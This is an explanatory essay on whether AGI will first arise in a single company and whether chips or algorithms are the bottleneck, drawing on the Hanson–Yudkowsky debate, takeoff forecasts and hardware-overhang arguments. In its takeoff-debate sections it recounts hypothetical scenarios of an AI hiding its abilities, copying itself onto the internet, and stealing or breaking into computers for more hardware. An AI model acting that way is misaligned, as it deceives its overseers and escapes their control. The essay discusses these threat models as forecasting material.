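# Will AGI first be built inside one AI company, and does the answer depend on hardware or software?

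## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do, at about their level or better. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2008 about where such a system would first appear. One company's research lab could build it alone, or several could build it within weeks of one another. A chip-design startup might reach it by making faster machines, or governments might pool money and staff in a joint project.

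The answer depends largely on what limits AI progress. In a software bottleneck, the limit is algorithms, data methods and engineering, so more chips alone help little and one team's insight could determine who is first. In a hardware bottleneck, the limit is the number or speed of chips. The advantage then goes to whoever can buy or make the most chips, since more ideas alone help little. Chip makers either compete to build AGI themselves or, as suppliers, have a lot of influence over who can compete.

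### What goes into a model

A frontier laboratory is a company's research organisation that trains models at or near the best general capability of the day. Epoch AI (2026), in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, estimated how many chips five of them were using at the end of 2025, counted in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip. The median estimates were 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about 1 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 615,000 for SpaceXAI. The error bars are wide (Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million), so OpenAI may not have been using the most. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so the firm that makes a model often doesn't own the chips.

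The models are very large sets of numbers, called parameters. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the model text or other data, measures how far its output is from the target, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Hardware performs the arithmetic, and software determines how much capability a given amount of arithmetic produces. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) counts four things as software: training algorithms, synthetic data (examples that AI systems generate for training), improvements that developers add after the main training run, and methods by which a finished model uses more computing power on a hard question. Within hardware, it separates chip technology (the research and design work at companies like Nvidia, TSMC and ASML) from chip production (the factories).

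Researchers often combine the two sides in one quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

"Compute" is short for computing power, and algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute it takes to reach a fixed level of capability. A laboratory that finds a way to train the same model with half the compute gains as much by this measure as one that doubles its chips. The formula does not cover how the laboratory finds the better method. If that search takes a lot of chips, the two factors are not independent, and the argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, economists' measure of how easily one input can replace another.

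### Training, experiments and inference

Laboratories use compute in three ways. They use training compute to make a model and inference compute to run the finished model for its users. They use experimental compute to test research ideas, mostly in trial runs that customers never see.

Experiments take a larger share of research compute spending than most outsiders assume. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared what three companies spent on research compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models. They estimated the cost of a run by dividing its total operations by the number a chip performs in an hour at realistic utilisation, then multiplying by an hourly rent of $1.50 to $3. (A run of 10^24 operations, at a quarter of the chip's peak speed and $2 an hour, comes to about $2.2 million.)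 OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which final runs took 9.6%. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending when they went public. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably account for a somewhat smaller share of operations than of spending.

A shortage of chips can hurt a laboratory that has enough for one big training run, because it also needs chips for the failed trials that show which big run is worth doing. The size of the biggest run is therefore a poor measure of who is using the most hardware. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more in total once experiments are counted, since the company's research compute budget grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

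But a follower can skip many of the trials. According to Denain and Wu, it can draw on publications and rumours, train on a leading model's output, work backwards from how that model behaves, or benefit simply from knowing that something is possible. They expected followers to put a larger share of their compute into final runs. MiniMax fits that expectation and Z.ai doesn't, but a sample of three companies is too small to settle the question.

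Inference competes for the same chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between research and serving around a billion users. The compute available for inference also determines how much a first AGI could do, because it limits how many copies can run and how fast. If the chips to run a million fast copies are already in data centres when the software arrives, there is a hardware overhang.

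### First at what?

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it had trained on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas. Axios reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". If he is right, AGI was first built inside one company, which had one of the largest stocks of chips in the world. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, agreed. He also pointed to the Nvidia hardware behind the model, as Kanchwala notes in *'AGI Has Arrived'*. But neither man gave a definition, test or threshold for AGI, as AGI Society points out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

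ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of general intelligence, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests systems on unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses (the software that connects a model to the test). Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. It scored up to 99.9% in a harness that also kept OpenAI's hidden reasoning data from one move to the next and condensed long conversations. In that second harness, at its highest effort setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

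ARC Prize still wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had warned when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI, and the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most of what people do. The two harnesses are also a small example of what software contributes. With the same model and effort setting, the second harness raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6% and cut the cost of the run by a third.

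*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a much more demanding definition. An AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In April and May 2026 the institute asked a panel of experts whether most panelists would agree, at some point before 2100, that such a system existed. The median expert put the chance at 80% and, supposing it happened, the date at 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave 2047. The survey came four months before Astra, and some panelists may have changed their forecasts since. But the gap of more than twenty years between Brockman's date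 and theirs is probably due more to the definition than to four months of news.

The wording affects who can be first as well as when. A laboratory that keeps its best model in-house can't be first under the institute's definition, and the cost limit makes inference hardware part of that definition. Including physical skills would favor a company with good robots. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticizes the definition behind one set of forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus as too strict, because robotics lags, and too loose, because it leaves out long projects and original scientific insight.

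Every extra condition also gives rivals time to catch up. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-6 at 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 on 2 September 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% on 13 October and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% on 9 November. The list does not match each score to a harness, so the small differences mean little. If a score in this range were enough to count as AGI, OpenAI got there first by six weeks, but if AGI requires more, at least three companies are still in the running. Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, used a looser standard, as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, and judged Anthropic's model to be "almost" there. According to Fortune (2026), Brockman said that AGI had come in bits and pieces and not in the one big moment he once predicted, in which case there may never be a clear first.

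### One organisation or many

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. People used to sort takeoffs mainly into fast and slow. In 2024 Richard Ngo, who had worked on these questions at OpenAI, proposed a different scale, from concentrated takeoff, inside one organisation in one country, to distributed takeoff, across many organisations and countries. This is close to an older contrast between local and global takeoff. In a talk that October, *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (Ngo, 2024), he explained that the number of actors matters so much because people who fear small groups such as terrorists see the danger in decentralised AI, while those who fear large actors such as states see it in centralised AI.

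Barnett (2024), in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, thought the scale important but too vague, because "concentrated" can mean three things, so two people can disagree about whether AI is concentrated and both be correct. Development may be concentrated in a few organisations, measured by their share of compute, revenue or research breakthroughs. Service provision may be concentrated if only a handful of firms run the models for everyone else, though a developer could also license its model to hundreds of hosts. Control may be concentrated if one government or one person decides what tasks the systems carry out. In October 2024, Barnett judged that development was clearly becoming concentrated and service provision moderately so, while control remained spread over a great many users.

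A commenter on Barnett's post doubted that these dimensions were separate and thought they looked more like a chain. The commenter argued that whoever has both the hardware and the software can cut everyone else off, and expected this to happen during a takeoff.

Barnett answered with a comparison to Amazon's cloud business. Amazon owns the servers and would prevail in a conflict, but it earns its money from customers, so it rents the servers out and lets the customers decide what to run on them. Contracts and law could protect users of AI as they protect bank deposits. He conceded that observers might misjudge who is really in control, and that a government could always nationalise everything. He said this would be a mistake about the facts and would not show that the distinction was flawed.

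The distinction is still useful as vocabulary. As a forecast, the reply is weakest on the point the commenter pressed, because it assumes that a company needs customers. During a takeoff, a laboratory might gain more by using its chips for AI research than by renting them out, and OpenAI was already keeping about half of its compute for research in 2025. Axios reported that OpenAI also restricted Astra's strongest cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, so developers do withhold things when they see a reason to. But the commenter's scenario requires a single actor at the top of the chain, and so far there isn't one. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, which both compete with its own AI laboratory.

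Where AGI is first created is a question about development. Provision and control affect how much its developer gains by being first.

### What each bottleneck would lead one to expect

Forethought's essay describes who would hold power in an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI at an accelerating rate. If better software is enough to drive it, the main delay in each round of improvement is the roughly three months it takes to train a new model, and the leading company could get far enough ahead to hold power alone. If it also requires better chips, the delays grow to many months and semiconductor firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands gain influence. If it requires more chip factories as well, each round takes years and involves a wide industrial base.

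The same reasoning applies to the run-up to AGI. Chips are also easier to observe than algorithms. Epoch AI could estimate how many chips the laboratories had from power disclosures, financial filings and its own study of data centres, but nobody can count unpublished algorithms that way.

| Scarce input | Who is first | How visible the approach is | How many rivals are close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | The team with the decisive idea, perhaps a small one | Hardly at all, until the model appears or someone leaks the idea | Few while the idea stays secret; many soon after it leaks, if they already have chips |
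| Hardware | Whoever can buy, rent or make the most chips | Plain well in advance, from factories, data centres and power supplies | Several, namely everyone with a similar stock of chips |

The rows are hypotheses for the cases to test, and they describe extremes. Chips may be the limit one year and ideas the next. Some evidence will fit both rows. If a laboratory with few chips catches up, the reason may be clever software, or only that someone else had already paid for the experiments. Chips still help even under a software bottleneck, since Forethought expects the company with the most chips and the best algorithms to move fastest.

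The 2026 scores show how hard it is to separate the effects of hardware and software. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic passed 97% on ARC-AGI-3 in the order of their estimated chip stocks at the end of 2025, which seems to favor hardware. But in July, before Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.16% against 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, though Anthropic had an estimated two-thirds as many chips as OpenAI. SpaceXAI, with about half as many chips as Anthropic, scored 10.05% in September, a week before a mid-sized Anthropic model scored 72.44%.

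## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate: one small team or a whole economy

In November and December 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether one small group could build an AI that outgrew the rest of the world. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had earlier spent nine years as an AI researcher. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which hoped to build a self-improving AI. They debated in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the blog posts and a transcript of the live debate.

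Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected machines to take over most mental work, probably within the century, and both thought economic growth could then become much faster. Most of Yudkowsky's critics doubted the speed he predicted, but Hanson mainly objected to the idea that the change would all happen in one place.

### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky thought researchers were missing only a few deep ideas about how intelligence works. In 2011 he guessed about ten, each roughly as important as Judea Pearl's work on reasoning about causes. He argued this partly from biology. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's but has almost the same areas, and the two lineages split only about five million years ago, which left evolution little time to build complicated new machinery. Yet only humans do science. So a small change in design can apparently produce an enormous change in ability,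 though Yudkowsky called this only a light suggestion about AI.

The next step is self-improvement. Suppose someone asks an AI to write a better method for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI's own memory uses the old method, it can install the new one in itself and be slightly better at the next task. People have invented writing and science, but they have never been able to rewrite their own neural circuitry. Yudkowsky compared the difference to a bond. An owner who spends the interest gains the same amount every year:

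y = m·t

Here y is the total return, t is time and m is the yearly payment. An owner who reinvests the interest gains in proportion to what has already built up, with m now the rate of return:

dy/dt = m·y, which gives y = e^(m·t)

Yudkowsky didn't think anyone could forecast a real AI with an equation this simple, but he concluded from it that a self-improving system will probably either stall or explode. A compiler (a program that translates code for a machine) can optimise itself once, run perhaps 50% faster, and then never improve again. Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that modified its own rules of thumb, made some progress and then stalled. But a more capable system might find improvements that each lead to more than one further improvement. Similarly, the reaction in a nuclear reactor dies out if each neutron leads to 0.9994 new ones and grows if it leads to 1.0006.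 He thought a smooth, moderate takeoff was unlikely because the rate of improvement would have to happen to fall between stalling and exploding.

He also expected the gains to stay with the project that made them. AI projects in 2008 used incompatible designs, and nobody could buy ready-made knowledge and plug it into a new system. Two AIs that had seen the same apple would store what they learned in incompatible forms. Improvements in code would be just as hard to sell to projects with different code. Meanwhile, the improving AI could get more hardware by renting it or by breaking into poorly defended computers on the internet.

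Yudkowsky described this scenario with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement". A small team combines published research with a few secret insights and builds a system good enough to reprogram itself, which then outpaces everyone else. He expected this last stage to take hours or weeks, but said his argument would still hold if it took two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but not unheard of.

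### Hanson's case

Hanson began the exchange with an imaginary company called UberTool. It has found a set of tools useful for improving one another, and it plans to spend millions improving them. It keeps the main improvements to itself, uses them to make its own toolmakers more productive, and stays closed until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

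The nearest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart understood what computers could do long before most people, and he had a skilled team working on tools for making tools. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its inventions had not made it radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much, because a useful tool also takes thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

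Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because too little of what his team produced improved its ability to produce more. A better mouse, for example, didn't improve its inventor's brain. This does distinguish Engelbart's team from a self-improving AI, but it doesn't answer Hanson's question of how much of the AI's ability would come from the parts it could quickly rewrite.

Hanson thought a mind was powerful mainly because of the knowledge, routines and strategies it had accumulated (its "content"), and that its overall design (its "architecture") mattered much less. He compared a mind to New York, which has plenty of badly placed roads and subway lines. Someone could design a better city and build it in the desert, but few people would move there, because New York's productivity comes from everything already in it. Hanson argued that a new AI would have to get all its content from somewhere,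 and Yudkowsky replied that it could read the internet.

Hanson estimated that an AI that went from unimportant to taking over the world would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky objected that human programmers would spend years on the early part of that growth, and that the AI would then need two to six orders of magnitude to reach advanced nanotechnology, with more growth after that. Hanson also wasn't persuaded by the growth equations. He argued that a real economy has dozens of factors that speed one another up, and that together they usually produce ordinary exponential growth. In his view, it's easy to write equations that predict an explosion by choosing two of those factors and leaving out diminishing returns.

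Hanson also expected AI companies to trade and copy each other's work. A new technology usually starts in many incompatible forms and then settles into a few standard ones, which lets everyone build on each other's improvements. A software company that moves to Silicon Valley also accepts that departing employees will take some of its secrets with them, because it gains from its neighbours' leaks. Yudkowsky said that in practice companies either publish research or keep it proprietary, and he couldn't think of any group of firms that deliberately traded discoveries only among themselves. He told the Jane Street audience that his own institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish.

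Hanson drew on three earlier jumps in the rate of growth: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Early humans displaced their rivals and could share almost nothing with them. Farming spread about half through the expansion of the first farmers and half through neighbours who copied them. Edinburgh and parts of northern Europe gained from starting the Industrial Revolution, but they needed a much larger economy around them. Hanson thought the first movers' advantage had shrunk mainly because information had become easier to copy. Yudkowsky thought AI would be more like the arrival of humans. Three cases are too few to show whether Hanson or Yudkowsky is right, but they suggest that the outcome depends on whether rivals can copy the leader.

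Neither man expected much from a state project. Yudkowsky said governments demanded progress reports when the work needed good researchers who were free to pursue long shots. Hanson thought secrecy made sense for a technology with strong military uses in a total war, but that otherwise a country usually gained more by sharing. He still gave the basement scenario a small chance, and was glad that somebody was working on it.

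### How much hardware the basement needs

In a December 2008 comment, Yudkowsky wrote that he suspected a mind roughly as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer of the time, or maybe even one from 1996. He thought evolution had designed the brain badly and that neurons were slow, firing at most a few hundred times a second, compared with a processor's two billion cycles. He called the estimate very rough, with "no real numbers behind it".

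Hanson said less about hardware but thought it mattered more to AI progress. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective written about fifteen years after the debate began, quotes his view that AI succeeds when computers become cheap enough to run old methods "more vigorously". In the live debate he also assumed that other people had basements with computers about as good as the small team's. If everyone has similar machines, only a better design can put one team far ahead, and Hanson doubted that any single design would help that much.

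A small team could plausibly build AGI first only if Yudkowsky was roughly right that a desktop computer is enough. In that case, thousands of groups already own the hardware they need, and the one with the right idea can go first. If the idea needs a warehouse full of chips, the team must persuade investors, find a supplier and wait for delivery, while other companies already have such warehouses. But cheap hardware also makes the AI easier to copy, so the team must either keep its idea secret or have an AI that improves faster than anyone can copy it.

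Hanson did accept one route to a sudden local lead, whole-brain emulation, in which engineers scan a human brain and run a model of it on a computer. He thought this was the most likely way for machines to gain human abilities. An emulation is useless until it is right, and then it works as well as a person. If there is a hardware overhang at that point, its developer can immediately run many copies, though Hanson thought it more likely that computing would still be expensive. If the last missing piece was an expensive scan, a consortium would probably form to pay for it, but if it was an accurate model of brain cells, the breakthrough would be harder to predict.

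### Weaker systems first

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, presented a new version of the case for gradual change in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that output currently takes about 25 years to double, so this change would still be dramatic, but people would see it coming.

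He reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already very useful. Likewise, an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. If these earlier systems spread, a newcomer with a better one has to outgrow an economy that already uses AI.

Chimpanzees are a problem for this argument, because they are a slightly worse version of humans and had almost no impact. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy gains in those abilities could go unrealized for a long time. AI companies are looking for useful abilities and will use each gain as soon as they find it.

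Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) took up the argument in an online exchange. Yudkowsky agreed that every powerful system would have a predecessor, but denied that the predecessor must have a similar effect. He argued that a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not be 95% as capable as a system with all 20. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, added only a little to existing AI technology and still broke the trend in Go. Weaker systems might have little effect on the economy because regulators hold them back. And even if evolution did not select for scientific ability, it produced a small set of changes that opened up many fields at once, so AI researchers might find such a set too.

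Yudkowsky illustrated this with a scenario that begins inside Google's laboratory DeepMind. An AI there helps to build smaller AIs, then redesigns itself, and the impressed staff give it ten times as much time on their graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models. It becomes more general, conceals its abilities, hides a copy of itself elsewhere on the internet and steals more processors. Yudkowsky stressed that this was only one possibility. It differs greatly from a scenario set in a basement with a 1996 desktop, because a large company supplies the hardware at the decisive moment.

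By this point the argument about how fast AI would take off had become largely separate from the argument about where AGI would be built. A sudden takeoff could start in a big company, and a gradual one could keep the same company in front throughout if it keeps spending the income from its weaker systems on more chips. Christiano was right that weaker systems would come first and spread, as OpenAI's billion or so users in 2025 show. His forecast about growth is still untested, and he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

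### Which predictions held up

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviews predictions from the 2008–2013 material that later events had tested. For each prediction, it compares how surprised Yudkowsky's and Hanson's readers would have been by what happened, and it rates Hanson's record slightly better overall.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who did better, according to the retrospective |
|---|---|---|---|
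| Is Cyc, Lenat's hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or brain emulation? | AI | Emulation, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Will advances in one AI project help the others? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
| Will AI systems be able to share what they have learned? | Only with difficulty | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than compute? | Yes | No | Hanson |
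| Does an AI need the knowledge people have accumulated? | Little, with the right design | A great deal | Unclear |

The result on compute matters most for who builds AGI first. The reviewer dates modern AI from 2012, when the researchers behind AlexNet, an image-recognition network, wrote their code to run on graphics processors, which let them train a much larger network. From then until 2020, the compute used in machine-learning training runs doubled about every six months. By 2026, training GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips, and nobody has achieved anything close to human ability on a 1996 desktop computer.

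One commenter on the retrospective thought it undervalued algorithms. If a new model matches one ten times its size after a tenth of the training compute, that seems to support Yudkowsky. It is evidence that better methods matter, but the largest companies can use them too. Yudkowsky later said that AI takes so much compute because of researchers' cognitive limitations, not because of a basic fact about computer science. He may be right, and no list of large training runs could prove him wrong. But the human researchers on a small team have the same limitations, so his explanation gives little reason to expect such a team to build AGI first.

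Nearly all the leading systems now use the same design, a kind of neural network called the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with text, speech and images. Yudkowsky didn't expect this. But several commenters objected to the claim that AIs can easily exchange what they have learned. The reviewer's best example was a pair of image generators that people can merge by averaging their parameters, and one commenter replied that this works only for that type of model. Language models can learn from one another's output but can't swap internal knowledge, and developers mostly retrain from scratch. The commenters have a good case about the technology, but the difficulty of sharing helps a company trying to lead alone less than it seems, since a follower that trains on the leader's output still gets some of the benefit.

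On whether AI needs accumulated human knowledge, Yudkowsky has pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. Hanson replied that he had always allowed for quick progress by narrow tools. Large language models, which are more general, learned from an enormous amount of human writing. This favours Hanson, though not entirely, because the models acquired that knowledge by training on internet text in bulk, much as Yudkowsky had said in 2011, without anyone entering it by hand as Lenat did for Cyc.

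Another commenter gave Yudkowsky a clear advantage on short timelines and very general designs, and Hanson a clear advantage on compute, heavy investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. Hanson's points count against a small team in a basement, but a few companies with hundreds of thousands of chips each are not a whole economy either. In 2008 Hanson listed about fifteen factors that affect how far the best firm gets ahead of the others. These included leaks and shared standards, which keep firms close together, and unequal resources, which drive them apart. Both have turned out to matter, as ideas have spread widely while the hardware needed to use them at full scale has become too expensive for almost everyone.

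### An approach nobody has found yet

All of this evidence comes from one family of methods. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, argued in 2025 that a different approach could make it plausible again for a small team to build AGI first. He thinks the brain's ability to learn rests on a fairly simple core that nobody has yet worked out, and that an AI built on it could need little compute.

Byrnes also expects such an AI to arrive with little warning. Language models are useful early because they imitate what people write. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, like AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that taught itself chess and Go, so it would look unimpressive for most of its development. Once it could do something striking that existing systems can't, he thinks reaching superintelligence would take no more than about 30 person-years of research. Researchers who got stuck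 on a detail could consult 100,000 neuroscience papers. He concedes that very profitable breakthroughs rarely come many years after they first become possible, but he cites Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases among those that did.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the first version of a new approach would be inefficient. It might need a thousand times the computation of a human lifetime to match top experts, and reducing that would take much more research. In the meantime, anyone with a big enough cluster could run the inefficient version. He expects someone with a large cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. From the Go programs, he estimated that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times more compute, which is far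 easier to find in a large data centre than in a basement.

Greenblatt also thought developers could combine an early version with language models or train it partly on human examples, which would make it useful sooner and the takeoff smoother. Byrnes doubted this. He said that making a person repeat whatever they hear would interfere with their understanding, and he expected imitation to hold back a brain-like AI in the same way. Another participant argued that evolution had found the brain's method in small steps, each useful on its own, so a partial version should be of some use. One reply was that someone who copies a finished steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

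Greenblatt's main point holds even if Byrnes is right about the simple core, provided that the first working version is inefficient, as first versions usually are. It also depends on the people with the cluster knowing about the new approach, which a small team could keep secret for a while. But if the team's prototype works and needs a thousand times more compute, the obvious next step is to rent a cluster or join a company that has one.

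## The hardware overhang argument of 2010

A team whose first prototype is inefficient must find a cluster to run it on. But if the missing idea takes decades to find, computers will keep improving in the meantime, and the first working version may need only a small part of the computing power available by then. Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute and Anders Sandberg, a researcher in Oxford, examined this possibility in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010), which they presented at a philosophy and computing conference in Munich in October 2010. By "singularity" they meant roughly what others call an intelligence explosion. The day after the talk, Sandberg summarised it on his blog in *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010).

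### From cheap computers to human-level AI

Shulman and Sandberg started from an older "hardware argument". One version came from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, claimed that AI improves at about the pace at which researchers get faster machines, and predicted that cheap machines would match the brain's processing power in the 2020s. Sandberg laid out the argument in three premises:

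1. Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper and faster chips, will produce cheap processors as powerful as a human brain by, say, 2040.
2. Once those processors are cheap, it will take at most 30 years for someone to write the software for human-level AI.
3. That AI will set off an intelligence explosion.

The explosion should therefore come by 2070. (The paper's version allows only two decades for the software and puts human-level AI before 2060.)

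Sandberg thought the first premise was pretty plausible. He thought the third was moderately plausible, because people can copy a skilled AI and run it fast. Critics usually attack the second, because having a powerful computer doesn't mean knowing how to program a mind. Faster hardware had helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, and it let researchers use larger datasets, but better software often produced larger improvements. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not grown nearly as much.

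Shulman and Sandberg suspected that AI research consists largely of steps that have to happen in order. Researchers must see the result of one experiment before they can start on the next, and important insights are rare. Sandberg's example was that 10,000 people working for one year probably can't beat 1,000 people working for ten. If so, extra staff and faster computers won't bring the date of AGI forward by much.

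### Why late means sudden

The argument then depends on how much hardware exists when the software first works. If the software is fairly easy to write, researchers will build a human-level AI as soon as any machine can run one. That first AI will need nearly all the hardware a rich project can afford, such as a future equivalent of Google's servers. This will leave little room for a second copy, and further growth will have to wait for more chips.

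If the software is hard to write, computers become powerful enough for AGI and keep improving for years before researchers get the software to work. The result is a hardware overhang, spare computing power that the developer can use to run many copies at once. The developer may also be able to run each copy faster. Salamon (2011), also of the Singularity Institute, expected speeds far beyond a human's if software was the bottleneck.

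So an optimist about software should expect an early and fairly gradual takeoff, while a pessimist should expect a late and sharp one. Sandberg thought it was "hard to coherently argue for a late but smooth singularity". An early takeoff is also more predictable, because its pace depends on chip production, which people can forecast. A late one begins with an insight that might come after decades of disappointing results, when few people are prepared. Sandberg worried that the leader would then have a strong first-mover advantage and a reason to compromise on safety.

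This seems to be a reason to hurry, and Sandberg did consider removing the software limits early, though he doubted that anyone could. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the overhang as an argument for moving fast. The companion website to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares criticises him in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* It points out that he then rushed to build far more computing hardware, which could add to an overhang. It also argues that since a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a person only about as much as a large light bulb, an AI that at first needs a large share of the world's chips might find methods that let thousands of AIs run on the same hardware.

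### Copies on the first day

Some invented numbers show what the two situations would mean for a race. Suppose one company has the largest cluster in the world, with a million chips, and is the first to get the software. Three rivals have 500,000 chips each. Then:

copies on the first day = chips in the cluster ÷ chips needed for one copy

| | One copy needs a tenth of the largest cluster | One copy needs a hundred-thousandth |
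|---|---|---|
| Chips per copy | 100,000 | 10 |
| Copies the first developer can run | 10 | 100,000 |
| Copies each rival could run with the same software | 5 | 50,000 |
| Doublings of the largest cluster since it could first run one copy | 3.3 | 16.6 |

If the largest cluster doubles every two years, going from one copy to ten takes about seven years, and going from one to 100,000 takes 33. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and at that rate reaching 100,000 copies takes just over eight years. These figures also assume that the computing power needed to run each copy stays the same.

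Ten copies of an AGI that think at human speed and never sleep do about as much work as 42 people with a 40-hour week, which would add little to a company with thousands of staff. While the company waits for more chips, its rivals have time to make the same software breakthrough. A thief with fewer than 100,000 chips couldn't run the software. The company's advantage comes mostly from owning the largest cluster, which it had before the breakthrough.

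With 100,000 copies, the company gains the equivalent of 420,000 people, perhaps forty times as many as all the frontier laboratories employ. Its rivals together own 1.5 million chips but can't run any copies without the software. If the software leaks, they can run 150,000 copies, more than the leader, and a university department with ten chips can run one. A big overhang therefore gives the first developer a very large lead for as long as it can keep the software secret. It has a strong incentive to use that time to improve the software or get more chips.

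In the example, 100,000 copies count as 100,000 researchers, which is hard to reconcile with Shulman and Sandberg's own explanation of the software bottleneck. If ten times as many people can't do ten years' research in one, extra copies will also get in one another's way. Making copies faster should help more than adding copies, because a faster mind gets through a sequence of thoughts sooner, though it still has to wait for experiments.

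### Who controls the spare chips

The inventor may not own the hardware that makes up the overhang. In the example, the inventor also has the largest cluster, but a small team with ten chips could run only one copy of its system, however many chips there were in the world.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) roughly estimates how much hardware is outside the leading laboratories. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the running chips. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta were together probably using under half. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, image generators, smaller companies' language models and other AI.

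A company can pay for access to these chips. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. If a competitor will rent out a data centre of that size, a laboratory with a much better model could probably find other sellers. Greenblatt and Mallen, who write about AI safety, describe this as a form of overhang, in which a leading developer earns revenue or impresses investors with a demonstration, then buys many more of the chips that the industry already produces. Factories could also switch from phone chips to AI chips, which would be quicker than building new factories.

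Assuming that AI surpasses the top human experts before 2040, Greenblatt guessed there was about a 60% chance that AI capable of taking over the world would arrive before AI had raised chip production more than tenfold above trend. A commenter found this too high, because past progress had come from scaling up chips, spending and algorithms together. Greenblatt said he might well change the number. It also covers several routes besides buying chips, so it is weak evidence about the overhang alone.

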